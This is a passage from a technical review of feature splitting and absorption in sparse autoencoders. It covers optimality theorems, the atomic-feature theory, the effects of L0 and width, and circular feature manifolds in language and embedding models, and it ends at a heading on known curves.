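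Shi and colleagues point out that the $\delta$ argument compares dictionaries only within one family, with features at right angles and of equal strength, so it does not prove that the best possible dictionary absorbs. Training experiments supply some of the missing evidence. Chanin and colleagues generated data from four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space and trained SAEs with four latents on it. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. If one feature (the child) could fire only when another (the parent) did, the SAE absorbed the parent into the child and left the two unrelated features intact. The objective and the width were the same in both runs, so the dependence between the features caused the absorption.

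Absorption was only partial when the parent feature's strength varied somewhat. On joint inputs, the parent latent fired at 0.22 when the parent's true strength was 1, and did not fire when the strength dropped to 0.75. The weak firing corrects for the variation, because a single latent cannot adjust the proportions of the two features it combines. Absorption also appeared without an L1 penalty, in a variant of the TopK SAE that limits the number of active latents per batch.

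Absorption might therefore help to detect hierarchies, because it makes the encoder and decoder asymmetric. The encoder subtracts the child feature from the parent latent, while the decoder adds the parent feature to the child latent. Chanin and colleagues suggest letting absorption occur and using it to recover the hierarchy. However, they also found a weaker asymmetry of the same kind when the child occurred without the parent 5 percent of the time, so the asymmetry may show only that two features usually occur together.

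### What an optimal dictionary cannot contain

The $\delta$ family shows one way for a dictionary to improve by absorbing. Dorrell proves something more general: a dictionary with two distinct latents, one of which fires only when the other does, is never optimal. The proof concerns the problem

$$\min_{W_{\text{dec}},\,z,\,b}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b - h\rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\right], \qquad z \ge 0,\quad \lVert d_i\rVert_2 = 1$$

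There is no encoder here, so the activations $z$ can take whatever non-negative values suit each input best. Dorrell also shows that the norm-weighted penalty has the same optimal solutions up to rescaling, so this result does not depend on scaling either.

At an optimum, no small change to the activations can lower the loss. Dorrell considers changes that mix a little of the other latents' activity into latent $i$, while the decoder adjusts to match. To state the resulting condition, divide each latent's activation by its average over all inputs, $u_j = z_j / \mathbb{E}[z_j]$, and let $\theta_{ij}$ be the angle between decoder vectors $d_i$ and $d_j$. Then for every latent $i$,

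$$\big(1 - \cos\theta_{ij}\big)_{j \neq i} \in \mathrm{conv}\big\{\, (u_j(x))_{j\neq i} \;:\; z_i(x) = 0 \,\big\}$$

The left side is a list of numbers, one for each other latent, that measure how far that latent's direction is from latent $i$'s. The right side is the convex hull (the set of all weighted averages) of the other latents' activations on the inputs where latent $i$ is off.

For a single pair of latents the condition is simpler. As long as both are off on at least one input, it requires that

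$$1 - \cos\theta_{ij} \;\le\; \max_{x:\, z_i(x)=0} \frac{z_j(x)}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}$$

Latent $j$ must sometimes fire while latent $i$ is off, and the further apart their directions are, the more strongly it must do so.

Let $i$ be a dog latent and $j$ a labrador latent that obeys activation implication. The labrador latent never fires while the dog latent is off, so the right side is zero. The condition then holds only if the cosine is 1, meaning the two latents have the same direction. If their directions differ, some small change lowers the loss.

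That change is the first step of absorption. The dog latent is active on every labrador input, so its activation there can fall slightly without becoming negative, while the labrador latent's vector tilts towards "dog" to make up the difference. For two independent features, the same subtraction would push one latent below zero on inputs where only the other feature occurs. Preventing this would require raising its activation on all other inputs, which would increase the loss more than the subtraction reduces it.

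Absorption restores the condition by making the two latents mutually exclusive. With the probabilities used above, the labrador latent fires on 5 percent of inputs at a constant strength, so its activation is 20 times its average whenever it fires. After full absorption, the dog latent is off on all of those inputs, so the right side of the inequality is 20, while the left side is $1 - 0.71 = 0.29$. The condition also holds with the two latents swapped, when the right side is about 6.7.

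Splitting restores it by removing the dog latent altogether and leaving one latent for each breed. For categories that never occur together, Dorrell shows that the full condition reduces to

$$\sum_{j\neq k} q_j\,(1-\cos\theta_{kj}) \le 1 \quad \text{for every } k$$

where $q_j$ is the probability of category $j$ and some inputs belong to no category. If the directions are at right angles, the left side is just the combined probability of the other categories, which is always below 1. Breeds that share a dog component have positive cosines, which makes the left side smaller still. Dorrell treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the other breeds".

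Given this result, if an optimal L1 dictionary contains latents for individual dog breeds but none that fires on all dogs, the model may still have a general dog feature, because the dictionary could not have contained a latent for it alongside the breed latents. The restriction applies only within one dictionary, so a latent in a narrow dictionary can still fire on all the inputs of a latent in a separately trained wider one, which is the comparison Luo and colleagues made.

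Dorrell derives a similar condition for concepts that a dictionary leaves out, and this condition weakens the argument from directions. If a narrow dictionary has a dog latent but no labrador latent, its dog latent must tilt towards the labrador direction. With the same probabilities, ignoring the penalty and the bias, the best single direction is about $f_1 + 0.30 f_2$. The combined labrador latent in a wider dictionary then has a cosine of 0.88 with the old dog latent, rather than the 0.71 it would have if the old latent pointed exactly along "dog". Some of the closeness between a latent and its successors may therefore arise because the older latent already blended them.

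### The test on GPT-2 small

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with the L1 objective. The test used about 65,000 tokens from OpenWebText, the collection of web pages that also supplied the training data. About 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5 percent of the tokens, which gives about 14 million ordered pairs. None of these pairs violated the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2 percent raised the number of pairs to 77 million, and there were still no violations. A less exhaustive search tested 25 latents against sets of up to 100 others and also found no violations.

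These results agree with the theorem, but the pairwise test is easy to pass. It depends on a maximum, so a pair can pass because of a single token on which the child fires without its parent. A child that fires with its parent 99 percent of the time would probably pass. The cutoffs also exclude most of the dictionary, including the rarest latents, which are likely to include many of the most specific children. Most pairs of latents are unrelated and would pass whatever the objective was.

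Dorrell applied the same SAE, unchanged, to activations from other layers to show that the test can fail. The table also gives the share of variance that the SAE left unexplained. A value above 1 means that the SAE reconstructed the activations less accurately than always guessing the average activation would.

| Layer | Violating pairs | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 146 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 22 | 0.47 |
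| 7 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 8 (training layer) | 0 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.38 |

In every violating pair, one latent fired only when the other did, but these pairs are hardly concept hierarchies. At layer 6, 18 of the 22 pairs have the same parent, a latent that fires on all of the first 40 tokens of a passage, though at layer 8 it fires on only some of them. Any other latent that fires only near the start of a passage at layer 6 therefore fires only when the parent does.

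Unfamiliar text had a similar effect. English Wikipedia produced no violating pairs, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. One parent latent responds to foreign words in English text. On French text, it fires so widely that a latent for words such as "as" and "like" fires only where the parent does. On Python code, a latent that responds to islands and beaches in ordinary English fires only where a latent for stray spaces does. Perfect nesting can therefore arise because one latent fires almost everywhere, so it is poor evidence of a conceptual relation without a check on what the latents represent.

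These comparisons show that the test can detect nesting, but they don't show that training removed any. In the clearest examples, the child mostly fired without the parent on the original data. For instance, one of the children at layer 6 fired 1,369 times at layer 8, and the parent was off in 951 of those cases. Those pairs had no hierarchy for training to break up. A more direct test would start with concepts known to be nested in the model and follow their latents during training.

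### Splitting in very wide dictionaries

Dorrell also asks whether splitting ever stops. If an input activates two latents with different directions, a new latent pointing at that input would reconstruct it just as well with less total activation, again by the triangle inequality. With unlimited width, an optimal dictionary would therefore use at most one latent per input.

Inputs can share a latent if they lie on the same ray, a straight line that starts at the decoder's bias $b$ and runs in one direction. Inputs within a distance $\lambda$ of the bias need no latent, because encoding them gives a higher loss than ignoring them. The smallest optimal dictionary therefore has one latent for each ray that contains any of the remaining inputs. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the best bias is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data.

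This limit depends on the shape of the data, and extra width does not always lead to more splitting. Data that vary along a single line need at most two latents, one for each direction. In Dorrell's simulation with points arranged in a cross, only four of the 30 available latents became active, one for each arm.

The number of rays bears little relation to the number of concepts. If every feature has a fixed strength, three colours and three shapes give nine rays, so the dictionary represents six features with nine latents. Ten breeds of dog, plus dogs of no stated breed, give eleven rays and no latent for dogs in general. If the strengths vary independently, each ratio between them is a separate ray, and the number of latents has no obvious upper limit. Splitting therefore need not stop once the dictionary is wide enough to have found all the model's concepts.

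Real dictionaries are far from this limit. The GPT-2 dictionary has fewer latents than there are tokens in the small sample that Dorrell used to test it. Knowing the limit also doesn't tell us the order in which latents split as a dictionary grows. A dictionary could separate dogs by breed long before it made less meaningful distinctions, and that order might reveal something about the model even if the limit does not.

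### Evidence for or against hierarchy

Dorrell asks whether splitting is evidence that networks don't encode hierarchies and answers "likely 'no'", because dictionary learning splits hierarchies even when they are real. A model could therefore represent both "base64" and "digits in base64" even if the general latent disappears in a wider dictionary, where one might expect to find both.

The same reasoning weakens splitting as evidence for a hierarchy. If a hierarchical model leads to splitting because nested latents are unstable, and a model without a hierarchy leads to it because latents for combinations lower the training loss, then splitting is likely in both cases and the Bayes factor is close to 1. The second claim is less secure than the first, because Dorrell's theorem applies directly to nested features, whereas the argument from combinations needs features that often occur together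 and a dictionary with spare capacity. Null controls, such as the test on two featureless clusters that Shi and colleagues describe, could measure how often splitting occurs without a hierarchy.

Some details of a split can still be informative. Absorption in a dictionary with no spare latents points to features that nearly always occur together. Latents with two equally good parents suggest independent features.

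The theorem's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can satisfy them without being optimal. The theorem also assumes that each input gets the best possible activations, whereas a standard SAE has to compute them with one linear map followed by a ReLU. Dorrell notes that the two sets of activations match when the decoder vectors are at right angles, but not in general. A real encoder may therefore be unable to make some changes that would lower the loss, including the fine distinctions needed to give every ray its own latent. It can still produce simple absorption, because the $\delta$ family uses an ordinary linear encoder with a ReLU.

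The largest open question is how far the result extends beyond the L1 penalty. Jin and colleagues' argument about slots suggests that TopK dictionaries should also absorb, and the batch experiment shows that they can. However, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that, with a suitable fixed limit on the number of active latents, large enough dictionaries recover both parent and child.

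## The view that parent features return in larger dictionaries

A parent latent that disappears as a dictionary grows may come back if the dictionary grows further. Peng and colleagues derive this from what they call the atomic theory, which holds that a model builds its representations from a fixed stock of basic features, or atoms, and that a large enough dictionary captures both the general and the specific ones. On this view, splitting is a temporary stage that occurs when a dictionary is too small, or too sparse, to give each feature in a family its own latent.

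### Atomic features

The theory starts from a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis. It postulates that every representation is exactly

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i$$

where the $a_i$ are unit vectors, no strength $z_i(x)$ is negative, and at most $K$ of the $M$ strengths are above zero on any input. The directions may overlap, but only up to a point. If $A$ is the matrix with columns $a_i$, there must be some $\gamma > 0$ such that $\lVert Av\rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v\rVert$ for every vector $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries. Two different codes with $K$ active atoms each differ in at most $2K$ places, so this condition ensures that they never give the same representation.

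By the first theorem, no dictionary can reconstruct every representation exactly with fewer than $K$ active latents. A dictionary that reconstructs them exactly with fewer than $M$ latents in total needs at least $2K$ active latents on some input, and one that does so with $M$ latents in total and $K$ active must consist of the atoms themselves.

This uniqueness depends on a "richness" condition, which requires every set of $K$ atoms to occur together, with strengths that vary freely. Leask and colleagues' imaginary network of colours and shapes fails the condition if each object has one colour and all strengths are fixed, which is why latents for combinations can describe it more sparsely. A parent and child also fail it, because the child never occurs without the parent, so the uniqueness theorem does not cover hierarchies and they need a separate theorem.

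### The recovery principle

A real SAE probably has far fewer latents than the model has atoms. The second theorem, the recovery principle, covers dictionaries with $m < M$ latents, of which at most $K$ are active at once. There is no sparsity penalty, and the reconstruction error has to be within a constant factor of the best possible. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all atoms outside the $m$ most common. The dictionary recovers atom $i$ if

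$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where the constant $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. Recovery means that some latent points in nearly the same direction as the atom and, above a suitable threshold, fires on nearly the same inputs. As $m$ grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, so rarer atoms pass the test and the common ones continue to pass it.

Peng and colleagues give the example of a person who usually sees a tree beside a sidewalk and coins the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, this person would need a second word that cancels the sidewalk. A vocabulary with separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" is no larger and covers every case. The argument works only if one sometimes appears without the other, so the theorem assumes that, among the cases where one atom is active, any other atom is absent in at least a fixed fraction.

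The proof matches latents to atoms by comparing the sets they belong to. If a dictionary accurately rebuilds all mixtures of some $K$ atoms, then some $K$ of its latents must span nearly the same space. If "dog" is the only atom common to all such sets of atoms that include it, the matching sets of latents also have exactly one latent in common, which is the dog latent.

The guarantee covers few atoms. If the $i$-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to $1/i^2$, the number of atoms covered grows only with the square root of the dictionary's width $m$, so a dictionary 100 times as wide is guaranteed to recover only about ten times as many atoms. In simulations with known atoms, SAEs recovered a much larger share than the theorem guarantees.

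### Families and molecules

The third theorem extends the principle to families that consist of a parent and two children, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. If $p_i$ is now the frequency of family $i$ and $T$ adds up the frequencies of the less common families, the dictionary recovers all three members when

$$p_i \ge C\,T\!\left(\left\lfloor \tfrac{m}{3} \right\rfloor\right)$$

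The division by three reflects the three latents that each family takes up. Here recovery refers only to when the latents fire, because the data no longer fix their directions. For a parent $i$, a child $j$ and any $\mu \ge 0$,

$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \mu z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \mu a_i)$$

On the right-hand side, both latents fire on the same inputs as before, but the parent fires more strongly when the child is present, and the child's decoder vector has lost some of the parent's direction to compensate. A child's vector can therefore point partly away from its parent's, so a search for related latents by cosine similarity could miss a parent-child pair.

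Peng and colleagues sketch a "molecular" model to explain why parents disappear at intermediate widths. A molecule is a decoder vector that mixes several atoms. Their example is a family with a "pet" atom and two children, "cat" and "dog". The result depends on how many latents the dictionary has for the family.

| Latents for the family | Decoder vectors, up to scaling | Latent that fires on both cats and dogs |
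|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 pet + cat + dog | the only latent |
| 2 | pet + cat; pet + dog | none |
| 3 | pet; cat; dog | pet |

The general latent is present at first, vanishes when the family has two latents, and returns when it has three.

However, adding a third latent is not enough by itself to bring the parent back. If every feature has a strength of 1, the two mixed latents already rebuild each input exactly with one latent active, so a third would not reduce the error. If the strengths of "pet" and "cat" instead vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a single "pet + cat" latent leaves an average squared error of $1/12$ on cat inputs. Separate latents remove this error only if the dictionary allows two active latents for one family, so the parent's return depends on the number of active latents as well as on width.

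Molecules can also form without any hierarchy, because they only require atoms that tend to occur together. One latent at width 4,096 responds to the word "transform", to the *Transformers* films and toys, to electrical transformers and to geometric transformations. These have separate latents in the widest dictionary. They share a word rather than a parent concept, so under the atomic theory, splitting alone is not evidence of a hierarchy.

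### Penalties and budgets

The hierarchical theorem and Dorrell's result concern different objectives, so they need not conflict. Dorrell's result is that an optimal dictionary never contains two distinct latents of which one fires only when the other does. It assumes an objective with an L1 penalty, which grows with how strongly each latent fires. Peng and colleagues' objective limits the number of active latents to $K$ and otherwise includes only the reconstruction error, so a latent that fires weakly counts as much toward the limit as one that fires strongly.

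Setting $\mu = -\delta$ in the reparameterisation identity gives the absorption family of Chanin and colleagues. In this family, every increase in $\delta$ lowers the L1 penalty, but only full absorption frees a place in the budget of active latents.

The two accounts also assume different feature strengths. Chanin and colleagues give both features a strength of 1, which keeps the reconstruction exact. Peng and colleagues allow the child to be stronger than the parent. Subtracting a share of the child's strength can then push the parent latent below zero, where the ReLU sets it to zero and the reconstruction is no longer exact. The reconstruction stays exact only if $\mu$ is zero or greater, and then the parent latent fires whenever the child does.

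This second assumption would not preserve the parent under a penalty. Suppose the dog and labrador strengths vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 on labrador inputs, and take $\delta = 0.1$. The cut-off at zero adds an average squared error of only about 0.00008, while the norm-weighted L1 penalty, before multiplying by its weight, falls from 1 to 0.954. Absorption with this $\delta$ therefore lowers the total loss if the weight is above about 0.002, and for smaller weights a smaller $\delta$ still lowers it. With a sufficient budget and no penalty, the same change only adds a small error, so whether the parent survives in this example depends on the objective.

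Both theorems describe optimal or nearly optimal dictionaries, which training may not reach. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained L1 SAEs on synthetic data with 256 features in 64 dimensions, and varied the share of feature pairs in which one feature could occur only with the other. None of the 200 main runs recovered all the features, and none had a latent that merged two of them. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but 10 to 28 times too many latents were active. The closest latent to a typical feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.47 to 0.73 with it, depending on the settings. Runs without nested features also failed, so hierarchy was not the cause.

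The data in that experiment were crowded, with up to eight features active on average in only 64 dimensions. Peng and colleagues had better results when they simulated families with eight active atoms in 512 dimensions and trained TopK SAEs with $k = 8$. In their central setting, 92 to 99 percent of latents had a match in every wider dictionary, judged by when and how strongly they fired. The two studies differ in both the number of dimensions and the type of SAE, so comparing them does not show which difference mattered.

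### Matches across widths and datasets

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector of 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions respectively. SAEs are usually applied instead to vectors that each represent one token inside a model that generates text. A whole passage may have many more active features than a token, and an embedding model doesn't have to predict the next word. The researchers suggest testing the theory next on activations inside generative models.

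The TopK SAEs were trained on about 90 million embeddings from 13 datasets, with widths from 512 to 131,072 in powers of two. The number of active latents, $k$, rose with width, from 32 at widths up to 4,096 to 64 at widths up to 32,768 and 128 at the two largest widths.

If dictionaries recover the common atoms first and keep them, many latents in a narrow dictionary should have counterparts in all the wider ones. For the Gemini model, 72.6 percent of latents at width 4,096 had a one-to-one match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 at every larger width. For the Nemotron model, 69.4 percent did. More common latents were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle implies.

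This result is weaker than it looks because the threshold is lenient. An equal mixture of "dog" and "labrador" just passes it, so a dog latent could count as persistent even after it had split. Matching by activation is a harder test. For rare latents that are either on or off, a child must cover about half of its parent's inputs to reach a correlation of 0.7. Under activation matching, 59.7 percent of the Gemini latents and 66.4 percent of the Nemotron latents at width 4,096 still persisted.

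Random variation in training accounts for some of the missing matches. Two Gemini dictionaries of width 4,096 that differed only in their random seed matched on 87.0 percent of latents. At width 32,768, only 54.5 percent matched, slightly more than the 48.5 percent that persisted at both larger widths. Much of the apparent turnover at that width may therefore have little to do with splitting.

Dictionaries trained on different texts should also share the atoms that are common in both. Peng and colleagues compared five training sets at width 16,384 and found matches for 26 to 59 percent of latents. As a baseline, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. At most 15 percent of its directions matched, and the median was 1 percent. This baseline is easy to beat, because principal components must be at right angles and shift with the mix of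 topics. The SAE range also includes comparisons with the full training set, which contains the other four.

This stability is evidence against the idea that wider dictionaries simply replace general latents with narrower ones. But latents could be equally stable in a model whose features formed no hierarchy, so evidence about hierarchy has to come from concepts with known parents and children.

### Recovering known hierarchies

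Peng and colleagues used three such hierarchies. The first groups 200,000 common English words by their opening letters, so words starting with "ab" fall under words starting with "a". The second places about 69,000 cities in countries and continents, and the third classifies about 123,000 species from kingdom down to genus. For each category, the researchers chose the latent and threshold that best identified its members in half of the data, then computed the F1 score on the other half.

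At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest at width 65,536 or 131,072. The number of parent-child pairs in which the parent and child each had their own good latent also increased with width. So, on average, general categories did not become harder to find as the dictionaries grew.

The city result is weaker evidence for coexistence than the other two. No dictionary reliably detected continents from the bare city names, so the researchers embedded two questions for each city, one asking for its country and one for its continent. They looked for the country latents in the first set and the continent latents in the second. A high score for both therefore doesn't show that the two latents fire together on the same text, which activation implication requires.

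The researchers also searched the widest Gemini dictionary for hierarchies without naming concepts in advance. They linked a broader latent to a narrower one if the broader latent was active on at least about 70 percent of the narrower one's inputs and the narrower latent was active on at most half of the broader one's inputs. After they removed links that skipped a level, 114,762 remained. One chain runs from food to potatoes to hash browns, and another from music to jazz to John Coltrane.

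Some of the links reflect topic or format rather than kind. For example, the food hierarchy includes latents for calorie questions and for the standard notice about percent daily values. A latent can also have several parents, so the hierarchy need not be a tree. All these tests lack a null control, and all are correlational. They show that latents fire on nested sets of texts, but not that the embedding model uses the broader feature when it processes the narrower one.

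### The dip in the "a" latent

Some parent features got worse before they got better, which the averages don't show. The clearest example is the latent for words that start with "a" in the Gemini dictionaries. For each two-letter opening, the table gives the percentage of words on which the best "a" latent fired.

| Width | $k$ | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100 | 96 | 88 | 99 |
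| 2,048 | 32 | 100 | 24 | 34 | 39 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100 | 95 | 93 | 98 |

At width 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" cover most of the words that the "a" latent misses, and their decoder vectors contain part of the "a" direction. This pattern, called absorption, has largely disappeared by width 131,072. The F1 score for "a" therefore falls and then rises as width increases, and several other letters show a similar dip.

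The widest dictionary also had a $k$ four times as large. When Peng and colleagues trained narrower dictionaries with $k = 128$ as well, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents. On this evidence, the "a" latent came back because more latents could fire at once, and a wider dictionary may not have been necessary. Besides the two largest widths, the control covers only 512, 4,096 and 32,768, so it could have missed a narrow dip around 2,048. Even so, the molecular model no longer provides a clear case in which too little width alone made a parent feature disappear.

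### What a wrong L0 does

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, explain why too small a budget would have this effect. They trained SAEs with different values of L0 on synthetic data built from 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the true features. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features together. The SAE with mixed latents reconstructed the data better than one with the correct directions and the same L0, with a mean squared error of 2.73 compared with 4.88. Training therefore moves an SAE away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

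The proof uses two orthogonal features, a parent and a child, and allows only one latent to be active per input. In the worked example, 40 percent of inputs contain the parent alone, 40 percent contain both features, and the child never occurs without the parent. If each feature has its own latent, the SAE can reconstruct only one of the two when both are present, and the expected error is 0.40. Changing the parent's latent to an equal mixture of both features halves the error. Full absorption, in which one latent represents the parent alone and the other represents the sum of both features, reduces it to zero. If two latents could be active at once, separate latents would also give zero error, so absorption would no longer improve reconstruction.

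A low L0 causes mixing between any correlated features, whether or not one implies the other. Features that seldom occur together also mix into each other's latents, but with a negative sign. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso removed the correlations in a smaller simulation, the mixing stopped. The mixing can be hard to undo, since an SAE that started with too low an L0 still had many wrong latents after they raised it to the correct value during training.

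The correct L0 also depends on width, which complicates the control with $k = 128$. A dictionary with 25 latents for the 50 synthetic features did best at an L0 of about 7.6, because it could represent only the more common features. By the same reasoning, 128 active latents may be too many for a narrow dictionary. This fits Peng and colleagues' results, in which raising $k$ from 32 to 128 at width 4,096 reduced the share of persistent latents from 72.6 to 58.7 percent for Gemini and from 69.4 to 63.6 percent for Nemotron. Separating the effects of width and L0 would require trying several values of $k$ at every width.

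Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments on generating models suggest that many existing dictionaries are too sparse. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, SAEs were best at identifying known concepts when about 200 latents were active (an L0 of about 200), whereas many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. Luo and colleagues used an L0 of about 50 on Gemma 2 2B. Their dictionaries were narrower, so the best L0 may have been lower than 200, but too few active latents could still explain some of the cases in which a child fired without its parent. The experiments with higher L0 tested how well latents identify individual concepts and did not track parents and children, so they don't show whether lost parents return in generating models.

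## The view that splitting cuts up continuous features

A latent may also split because the feature behind it is continuous. If a model represents the time of day as a position on a circle, no single direction covers the whole circle, and a wider dictionary can divide it into shorter arcs. The narrow latents then look like children of a broad one, but the circle has no natural boundaries, so the apparent hierarchy depends on where the dictionary divides it. Researchers call such a curve or surface a manifold, and the smallest flat space that contains it (a plane, for a circle) its subspace.

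On this view, an activation is still a sum of features, but a feature need not be a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates separates it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. A feature made up of dog breeds, each with its own direction, would be reducible because the breeds don't occur together. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates depend on each other and nearly every point has nonzero values for both.

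### A circle cut into arcs

Suppose the activations for times of day lie on a circle of radius 1, with one full turn every 24 hours, and $n$ latents point at equally spaced angles. If only one latent can fire on each input, the input with the largest error lies halfway between two adjacent latents, at an angle of $180^\circ/n$ from both. Its squared reconstruction error is $\sin^2(180^\circ/n)$.

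If two latents can fire at once, neighbouring latents can reconstruct every point between them exactly. Adding more latents then cannot reduce the error, but it still reduces the L1 penalty, which with $n$ latents is $1/\cos(180^\circ/n)$ halfway between two neighbours.

| $n$ | Worst angular error, one active | Worst squared error, one active | Worst L1 penalty, two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45° | 0.50 | 1.41 |
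| 8 | 22.5° | 0.15 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 11.25° | 0.04 | 1.02 |

Either way, a wider dictionary gains by cutting the circle more finely, though each doubling gains less than the one before.

The resulting tree is arbitrary because it depends on where the narrow dictionary's latents happen to point. Suppose again that only one latent is active at a time, and that a wide dictionary has eight latents covering midnight to 3:00, 3:00 to 6:00 and so on. If the first of a narrow dictionary's four latents points at midnight, their arcs run from 21:00 to 3:00, 3:00 to 9:00, 9:00 to 15:00 and 15:00 to 21:00. The wide dictionary's latents for 3:00 to 6:00 and 6:00 to 9:00 are then siblings, under a parent that a researcher might label "around dawn". If the first narrow latent points at 3:00 instead, the arcs start at midnight, 6:00, noon and 18:00, and the same two latents have different parents, "small hours"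 and "morning".

None of the four sibling pairs in one tree is a pair in the other. Yet both trees satisfy activation implication perfectly, and each child in both has a cosine of 0.92 with its parent and only 0.38 with the next-best candidate. Readable names, similar directions and clean nesting therefore cannot show that either tree belongs to the model.

### Days and months

Engels and colleagues expected the sparsity penalty to make a dictionary cover a circle with many similar latents, so they searched for circles by clustering decoder vectors. They then reconstructed activations from one cluster at a time. In GPT-2 small, three of 1,000 clusters showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in circular order. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The three GPT-2 clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively on a combined score for irreducibility.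 The researchers could interpret few of the other clusters, so it is unclear how common such features are.

Some models use these circles. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as which day is two days from Monday, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. Engels and colleagues changed only the position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

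It is less clear that the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very late" on a given day shifts the activation towards the next day, as expected if the circle represented time. But Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that clock times moved Llama 3.1 8B's weekday activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

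Gupta and colleagues conclude that weekdays are closer to seven discrete states arranged in a circle. If so, the boundaries between days are real, and a dictionary with one latent per day cannot meaningfully divide the circle any further. The circle still gives no reason to group Monday with Tuesday rather than with Sunday, so it does not determine a single hierarchy. Whether the same is true of concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, remains open.

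### How far the cutting goes

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, generalise the arithmetic of the circle. Suppose that a feature covers at least a patch of a sphere of radius $t$ in a $d$-dimensional subspace, and that at most $k < d$ latents can fire for it. To keep the error below a small $\varepsilon$ everywhere, the dictionary needs at least

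$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

latents, where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For a circle with one active latent, the exponent is 1, so halving the error requires about twice as many latents. Once $k$ reaches $d$, a fixed set of $d$ latents is enough, or $2d$ if activations cannot be negative. Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that an L1 penalty favours extra directions even when the dictionary can already reconstruct the feature exactly.

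These extra latents come at the expense of other features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a choice of how many latents $n_i$ to give each feature:

$$\min_{n_1, n_2, \dots} \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Here $p_i$ is the frequency of feature $i$ and $L_i$ is the loss on it. They assume frequencies fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the loss on each feature falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features discovered grows in proportion to the width $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, because most new latents go to common manifolds. In one simulation where the most common feature was the only manifold, a dictionary of 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features.

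Whether an SAE keeps splitting a continuous feature in practice depends on the shape of the manifold. When Michaud and colleagues trained L1 SAEs on a circle of fixed radius, the loss kept falling until there were dozens of latents. When the radius varied between 0.5 and 2, as it would if the feature varied in strength, the loss stopped falling at about $2d$ latents. They regard this as probably the strongest argument against runaway splitting.

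The encoder may explain the difference. A ReLU latent fires when the input's component along its encoder vector exceeds a fixed threshold. If that threshold limits a latent to 22.5 degrees on either side at radius 1, the latent fires up to 62.5 degrees away at radius 2 and never fires at radius 0.5. This makes it hard to keep arcs narrow when the feature's strength, represented by the radius, varies. In a TopK SAE, a latent fires when its activation is among the k largest, not when it exceeds a fixed threshold, so varying strength need not prevent the SAE from dividing a circle finely.

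Dalili and Mahdavi show that the limit on active latents in a TopK SAE can strongly affect how many latents a feature occupies. On synthetic data, a 16-dimensional feature occupied about 32 latents, twice its dimension, when 64 latents could be active, and about 647 when only 32 could. A four-dimensional feature occupied about eight in both cases. This kind of splitting, like the disappearance of the "a" latent in Peng and colleagues' embeddings, can result from too low an L0.

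Michaud and colleagues also checked SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B for latents with nearly identical neighbours, which should be common if the SAEs cut continuous features very finely. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the dictionary they examined closely, those neighbours did not fire on any of more than 250 million tokens, so they were not covering short arcs of a curve.

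### Known curves in Claude and Llama

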